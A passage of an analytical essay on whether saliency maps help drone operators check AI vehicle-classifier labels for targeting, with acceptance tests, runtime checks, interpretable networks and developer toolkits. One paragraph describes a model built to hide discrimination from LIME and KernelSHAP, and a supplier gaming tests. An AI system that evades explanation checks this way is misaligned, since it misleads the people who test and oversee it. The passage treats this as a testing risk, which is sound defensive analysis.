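The errors that matter most are likely to affect all three items at once. If a decoy gets a high 2S1 score, the network will output "2S1" with high confidence, and a faithful map will probably highlight the decoy's hull.

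The same mistake is possible with video. A drone may record ten frames in a second, each with the same label and a highlight in the same place. Applying the map's ratio once for each frame would raise the chance from 0.80 to 0.87, but the tenth frame shows almost the same view as the first, so the network will probably repeat any error it made on the first. New frames add more if the drone has moved enough to show another side of the vehicle, though the network and sensor are still the same.

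The operator's judgement is a partly separate source, because a person does not process the image the way the network does. It is less separate if the operator saw the label first and looked for a howitzer because of it. The operator and the network also rely on the same sensor, so both may misidentify a decoy that looks right in the image. An officer further up the chain of command might receive the software's label and the operator's approval and count them as two sources, even though the operator approved because of the label.

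### What no map can show

A saliency map explains an output of the network, so it cannot be used to determine anything the network does not predict. The network's outputs for the scene are ten vehicle classes, none of which indicates who controls the vehicle, whether its crew has surrendered, or who is nearby.

Suppose the operator judges, from the front line and other reports, that a 2S1 in this field has a 90% chance of belonging to the enemy. The chance that the vehicle is an enemy 2S1 is then

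0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

With a highlight on the vehicle, the probability that it is a military target rises to 0.73. Even if the operator were certain of the vehicle's type, the probability would be only 0.90, and raising it further would require information about who controls the vehicle.

A saliency map can draw attention away from what matters. Suppose the crew has tied a white cloth to the gun barrel and people are standing beside the vehicle. If neither affects the howitzer score, a faithful map will colour both blue, and an operator may take the blue to mean that neither matters for the attack. Strong overlay colours may also make small figures harder to see.

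People further away may not be in the picture. If the crop is 128 pixels wide and each pixel covers 30 centimetres, it shows an area about 38 metres across. With the howitzer in the middle, an apartment block 50 metres away is outside the crop.

A detector with a class for civilians could help find people in the wider image. A saliency map could then explain why the detector had reported a particular person, but the absence of highlights would not show that nobody was there. Surrender and control of a vehicle are harder to turn into output classes because they depend on earlier events and on information from outside the image. The crew may also surrender after the drone has taken the image.

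### The map as a cheap warning

The best argument for saliency maps is that a highlight off the vehicle can warn of a wrong label. A gradient map takes only one backward pass, so even a weak warning might be worth having. In the example, 60 of the 1,000 labels get a warning, and 20 of those are wrong. If the operators reviewed 60 labels chosen at random, they would expect 12 wrong ones. Reviewing the flagged labels therefore finds eight more errors for the same amount of work.

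A perfectly faithful map would do much better, flagging all 200 labels based on the ground, 80 of which are wrong. It would still miss the other 120 errors, where the network relied on the vehicle.

The argument is sound in principle, but the warning's value depends heavily on how faithful the map is. It also depends on the display, which may colour the ground blue if many pixels each contribute a little. A useful warning system would also have to count the radar shadow as part of the vehicle, because relying on the shadow can be legitimate.

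The map should also be compared with other readily available warnings, such as the confidence score the software already gives every label. Operators could review the 60 labels with the lowest scores instead. If more than 20 of those were wrong, the confidence score would be the better warning. If the two warnings picked out different errors, using both could make sense.

A fair test has to weigh the 60 warnings against the 940 highlights that look reassuring, 180 of which belong to wrong labels. Suppose operators catch all 20 errors that come with a warning, and would have approved all 20 without the map. The map still does more harm than good if the reassuring highlights lead operators to approve more than 20 errors they would otherwise have stopped, which is more than one in nine of the other 180. Some user studies found that maps made people more willing to accept wrong labels, so this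 could realistically happen.

Hiding the map by default could reduce this problem. The software could measure how much of the importance falls on the vehicle and its shadow, and alert the operator only when that share is unusually low. Operators would get the warnings without seeing 940 vehicles highlighted in red. They might still treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the label is right, but that is probably less persuasive than a bright highlight on a turret.

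A warning is also useful only if it can change what the operator does. If the operator needs a chance of 0.90 to pass the target on, they should look for more evidence whether the map raises the chance to 0.81 or lowers it to 0.67. If they need only 0.75, a warning changes the decision because it lowers the chance below that level. With a starting belief of 0.80, the map can affect the decision only if the required level is between 0.67 and 0.81.

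### Whether a map slows a hasty approval

Another argument for saliency maps is that an operator who has to study one will take longer to approve a target, and may notice something in the extra time. The argument has some appeal given how fast AI-supported targeting has become.

In May 2026, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East command from weeks to hours. Witnesses at a September hearing in Congress (announced in Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026) warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The debate followed the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.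 UN-backed experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there, but the White House rejected the finding (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Gulf News). An internal Pentagon inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of a Bloomberg story (*Bloomberg*, 2026). These accounts concern old information about a building, not saliency maps.

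Before the Minab strike, officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If that account is right, people under pressure can ignore even a warning that names the problem, and a saliency map that highlights a patch of grass in red is a much less explicit warning.

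Showing operators more evidence does not necessarily slow them down. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence behind a risk score. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score. The story illustrates how a fixed deadline can defeat the purpose of providing more evidence, though it does not establish how real analysts behave. A reassuring saliency map might even speed up an approval, because the operator can cite it as a reason to stop looking.

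The sonar trial with mine hunters is better evidence, because the delay there brought no gain in accuracy. To find out whether a map helps more than the delay alone, a trial would need at least three groups: operators with a map, operators without one who must wait just as long before they can approve, and operators who can approve at once. If the second group did as well as the first, the armed forces could get the same benefit by using a timer to delay approval.

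Time spent on the saliency map also leaves less time for the wider image, where the apartment block would be. An operator who has a minute to decide and spends 20 seconds on the map has 40 seconds left for the rest of the image.

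## Checks that tell an operator or tester more

Testers and operators need different checks. A tester can spend months on a classifier before anyone relies on it, finding out how it behaves across thousands of images and whether its saliency maps would reveal a fault. An operator with a minute to decide can do little to test the classifier, and needs to know whether one label on one vehicle is right.

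### Five steps before fielding

The table sets out an acceptance procedure, starting with the step that needs the least work. A map that fails any step should stay off the operator's display, though developers may still find it useful. The limits are suggestions, and a programme should set its own before anyone sees the results.

| Step | What the tester does | Result that bars the map |
|---|---|---|
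| 1. Randomize the weights | Redraws the maps after replacing every weight of the network to be deployed | Analysts cannot tell which maps came from the trained network |
| 2. Plant flaws | Trains copies of the network that depend on a known cue outside the vehicle | Flawed copies produce highlights on the vehicle about as often as normal copies |
| 3. Run masking controls | Removes or replaces the vehicle or the background | Labels change with the ground, but the maps put nearly all the importance on the vehicle |
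| 4. Test in new scenes | Uses images from places that were not in the training data | Wrong labels have a highlight on the vehicle about as often as right ones |
| 5. Report errors by condition | Breaks down the results by viewing angle, terrain, sensor and vehicle class | There are no results for the conditions in which operators would see the map |

In the first step, analysts see two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a random network, and pick the one they think came from the trained network. With 100 pairs, guessing would give about 50 right answers, and 59 or more would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. Some of the images should contain a second object, because even a random network may respond to a vehicle that is alone in a crop. A pass proves little, because maps that turn into noise are easy to pick out. Sarpong and Commey classify randomization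 tests as necessary but not sufficient. The step also requires access to the weights, so the buyer of a sealed product has to secure that access in the contract.

The tester should use the exact network, attribution method and display settings that operators will get. Elangovan and Ting argue that the stability of an explanation is a property of the model and method together. Their chest X-ray results show how much a map can change during training. Between an early and a late stage, ResNet50V2's highlighted areas overlapped by only 0.52 with LayerCAM and 0.38 with Grad-CAM++, on images it had classified correctly both times. Some of that change may have been right, since the network was still improving, but a supplier who retrains a classifier can't assume that the old test results still apply. Testers should also report results for each type of vehicle, because averages can hide a weak class.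 For Covid-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++.

For the second step, Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol developed for text classifiers: insert a known cue, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. They warn that the planted cue has to match the suspected fault. A text tag in the corner would be too easy for a vehicle classifier. A better flaw is slightly brighter ground behind every 2S1 howitzer in the training data. The tester can verify that a copy has learned it by brightening the ground behind trucks and counting how many the copy labels "2S1". The map gives a useful warning if the highlight then falls off the vehicle in 60% of the flawed copies' maps and 5% of the normal copies' maps, but not if the figures are 12% and 10%. Even a good result covers only flaws outside the vehicle,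 because the map shows only location and cannot reveal that a network relies on paint.

In the third step, the tester checks the classifier before the map. Shaya recommends reporting background-only and target-only results next to any accuracy figure. These results show which clues the data contain, but to find out which clues the deployed network uses, the tester has to paste vehicles onto other ground and run that network again. The join between vehicle and ground may also affect the label. The tester can allow for this by pasting some vehicles onto ground from images of the same class and others onto ground from different classes, since both sets have joins. If the labels change only in the second set, the network is using the ground, and a map that assigns 95% of the importance to the vehicle fails to show this.

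A dishonest supplier could prepare for tests that use artificial images by building a classifier that treats pasted images differently. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar attack, in which a model discriminates on ordinary data but not on the altered inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so its explanations hide the discrimination. Real images from new places are harder to prepare for, provided the supplier has never had them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gives testers related advice in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), which says teams should save some data for later because they will almost certainly split their training and test data badly the first time.

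New scenes also produce many more errors, and testers need those errors to measure how much a highlight adds. Suppose a highlight falls on the vehicle for 950 of 1,000 right labels and 900 of 1,000 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then probably between 1.03 and 1.08, so the tester can be fairly sure that the highlight is evidence for the label, but only weak evidence. The classifier may fail this step before the map does, since the best published result Shaya cites for ordinary brightness images in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes is 33.6% accuracy.

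For the fifth step, a single accuracy figure is not enough because accuracy varies with viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on equal numbers of ATRNet-STAR images and tested them at depression angles absent from their training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained on one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. A drone's software has access to the viewing angle, so it could show the operator the measured error rate for that angle instead of the heat map.

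The display would need more than the share of "2S1" labels that were right in testing, because that share depends on how common howitzers are. Suppose a classifier gives the label to 90% of howitzers and 5% of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in an area are howitzers, 95% of the "2S1" labels are right. If only one in 20 is a howitzer, 49% are right. Testers should therefore report how often the classifier gives the label to howitzers and to other vehicles, along with the number of images used to measure each rate.

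### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for anyone who reports or relies on attribution results:

- The first three items fix the question. They cover the model and the output that the map explains, what counts as a feature and how the display changes the scores, and the fill value.
- The next four describe the method. They cover what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling plan, the mathematical properties the method has, and its approximation error and random seeds.
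- The last three concern evidence. They ask for at least one randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

A complete answer can be short. In one worked example, integrated gradients with 200 steps explains a ResNet-50's class score, using a heavily blurred image as the baseline. The entry lists an error below 1% compared with a 2,000-step calculation, a passed randomization test, an insertion score of 0.74 and a warning that the blurred images along the path may cause artefacts.

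For the howitzer display, the supplier's answer to the second item would show whether the software takes absolute values and stretches every map to full colour. But the checklist covers disclosure and sets no pass marks, so a supplier could answer all ten items truthfully and still deliver a map that highlights the vehicle every time. It has no item on how the maps look when the classifier is wrong, or on whether people do better with them. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

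Elangovan and Ting want claims of stability either to hold across several attribution methods or to name the single method they cover. Otherwise a supplier could report InceptionV3's good LayerCAM result and leave out its Grad-CAM++ result. Their rule would not catch an unfaithful method. An edge detector, for example, is perfectly stable because it gives the same map before and after retraining.

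### In the minute before a decision

Software can directly test how much the network relies on the ground around a vehicle. It cuts out the vehicle and its shadow, pastes them onto 20 pieces of ground from other places, and runs the classifier on each. At 35 images a second this takes about 0.6 seconds, and the operator gets a result such as "2S1 on 19 of 20 backgrounds". If the label holds on only 8, the operator has good reason to distrust it. The check needs an accurate outline of the vehicle, and the pasted edges may themselves change the label. In radar images, cutting out the vehicle also removes its traces in the surrounding ground. A stable label can still be wrong, because a network that mistakes a shiny lorry for a howitzer may do so on any ground.

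A second automatic check warns the operator when an image is unlike the training data. The software compares the network's internal values for the image with those for the training images, and warns if they are unusually far apart. This adds very little computing time. If the designers set the limit so that 95% of familiar images pass, the other 5% raise false alarms. In a new region nearly every image might raise one, and operators would soon ignore the warnings. The check can also miss the cases that matter most. If the network has never learned to tell a combine harvester from a howitzer, it may give them similar internal values, and the harvester will then count as familiar, as will a good decoy.

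Both of these checks concern the network. The operator can learn more about the vehicle by comparing its image with reference images of a 2S1 and of the most likely alternative, taken by the same kind of sensor from a similar angle. The operator can then count road wheels or look for a gun barrel without relying on the network. This takes perhaps 20 seconds of the minute, and somebody has to build and maintain the reference library. If the software picks the alternative from the classifier's ten classes, it will never show a tractor or a decoy. Radar images are also hard to compare without training, because a small change of angle can move the bright points.

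A contrastive map could show the operator where to look. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison et al., 2023) describes a related method for telling apart two people who look alike on surveillance video. The software trains a small classifier to separate pictures of the two people, then covers parts of each picture to find which parts matter. In the paper's examples, it marks a missing logo or different shoes. Applied to a T-72 and a BMP-2, it might mark the gun, but it might equally mark a fuel drum that only one of the photographed vehicles happened to carry. An expert would need to check the marks before they went into a reference library.

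A second sensor can add the most, because it measures something new, such as the heat of an engine. Suppose an infrared camera confirms 90% of real howitzers and 20% of other vehicles, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the chance that a howitzer label is right starts at 0.80, the camera's confirmation would raise it to 0.95. That assumes the two sensors make unrelated errors. If half of the wrong labels come from heated decoys that the camera confirms as often as real howitzers, it will confirm 55% of wrong labels. The ratio then falls to 1.6 and the chance to 0.87. That is still a larger gain than the highlight on the hull gave in the earlier example.

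Confirming a target with a second sensor is also the hardest of these checks to carry out. Another aircraft may have to fly over, and the vehicle may have moved by the time the aircraft arrives. In a column of similar vehicles, the operator may confirm the wrong one.

### Networks with built-in explanations

Some networks produce an explanation as part of their computation, so no separate attribution method can misrepresent them. In an ordinary vision transformer, the patches of an image exchange information at every layer, and by the end each patch's values depend on the whole picture. The Hindered Transformer (HiT), introduced by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, blocks most of that exchange. It processes the patches separately, while a summary collects a weighted contribution from each of them at every layer. The class score is then a plain sum:

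S = sum over patches i and layers l of c(i,l)

Here c(i,l) is what patch i adds to the class score at layer l. A patch's value in the map is the sum of its contributions over all layers, and the values in the map add up exactly to the class score.

HiT is less accurate than an ordinary transformer. On ImageNet it scored 75.0%, against 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer, and 83.6% for a better-trained version of DeiT-B. On five smaller image sets, of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets, it scored 5 to 7 points lower than DeiT-B. On cars, its error rate was 13.8%, nearly double DeiT-B's 7.0%. An operator using HiT would therefore get an exact account of a classifier that makes more mistakes.

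The exact sum also can't be used to predict how the class score would change if part of the image changed, because the weight of each patch depends on the other patches. Suppose the turret and the ground each have a weight of 0.5, and their values for "2S1" are 8 and 2. The map then assigns them 4 and 1, and the class score is 5. If a net hides the turret and its weight falls to nearly zero, the weight of the ground rises to about 1 and the ground contributes about 2. The score falls by about 3, not by the 4 that the map assigned to the turret.

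Some of the map's detail is also set by convention. HiT merges neighbouring patches in blocks of four as it processes an image, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0%. The map then divides each merged block's contribution equally among its four patches, regardless of which ones mattered.

Even a perfect division would not explain why the network chose the label. Jeanneret and colleagues found that HiT's maps focus on the object whether the answer is right or wrong, and they state that the maps show where the evidence was but not which features the network used. On bird photographs, the centre of the map fell inside the box around the bird 93.4% of the time. HiT misclassified at least a fifth of those photographs, so even if every map centred outside the box belonged to a wrong answer, about two thirds of the wrong answers would still have a map centred inside it. The likelihood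 ratio of a well-placed map is therefore at most about 1.5.

Prototype networks come closer to giving a reason. They compare patches of the image with stored examples, called prototypes, and compute the class score from the similarities. A display could show the operator that part of the vehicle resembles a particular turret from the training data. Prototype networks need not lose much accuracy. ProtoPFormer, a transformer version, scored 84.9% on the birds and 90.9% on the cars, against 83.0% and 92.4% for an ordinary transformer of similar size. These figures come from different studies, however.

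Such a network's score is guaranteed to come from the similarities it lists, but a person may not see the same similarities, since two patches can match in brightness or texture as well as shape. Jeanneret and colleagues also point out that ProtoPFormer's patches exchange information before the comparison, so a patch over the turret may carry information about the gravel beside it. Networks of both kinds therefore need to be tested with planted flaws and new scenes, like any other network.

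### Maps as a developer's tool

Defenders of saliency maps have a stronger case when the user is a developer. Hu and colleagues at the software company Kitware built the open-source toolkit xaitk-saliency with funding from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They describe a hypothetical case of two aircraft detectors with similar test scores, one of which has learned to recognise the aircraft's shadows. Saliency maps might reveal this difference when the scores would not.

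A developer who sees a highlighted shadow can remove the shadow and run the detector again. If the map was misleading, the developer has lost only a few hours. Developers also know the true labels and can look for patterns across many images, which is how researchers noticed the highlighted clutter in MSTAR. An operator has one image of unknown content and may have only one chance to judge it.

In the toolkit's own trial, Hu and colleagues compared two detectors on drone images of streets. The saliency maps suggested that one recognised pedestrians by the head and feet and the other by the torso. Hu and colleagues did not test which detector would do better on new data, and they leave open whether the quality of a map predicts that. The maps therefore give a developer ideas to test.

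American defence testers appear to use the toolkit in much this way. The toolkit is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), shared test software from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO). In its 2024 slides, CDAO describes JATIC as focused entirely on testing models, starting with image classifiers and object detectors. A separate framework covers tests of whether a system helps people make informed decisions. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million contract for the toolkit and a companion that simulates realistic image degradation. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the company is exploring whether saliency maps can help explain why models fail on the degraded images.

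OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to running the toolkit with other JATIC software, recommends using the toolkit sparingly. One map may take 1,000 or more runs of the detector and needs human judgement to interpret, so the guide suggests picking a few important images, such as those on which two models disagree. It also advises filling hidden areas with the dataset's average grey (colour values 111, 112 and 111), but its main example mistakenly uses 11 as the last value, which gives olive green. The checklist's item on fill values could catch this error. The guide includes no weight randomization test.

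The line between developers and operators is not firm, however. XAITK's description of its toolkit is written for data scientists and developers, but that includes people who want to add saliency maps to a product. In a training session announced in Kitware's *The Geospatial Intelligence Symposium (GEOINT)*, the company presented the maps as a way for intelligence analysts to understand why a model gave its result. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that developers emphasise explainability for operators early, partly because unfamiliar machine-learned tactics can put operators off a system. That is a reasonable concern, but error rates for the current conditions and a set of reference images would address it better than an untested heat map.

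Outsiders may now find it harder to follow how the Pentagon uses such tools. Its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after a September 2026 executive order. The head of the office said existing programmes would continue without interruption, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website no longer gives basic details of its priorities and structure.
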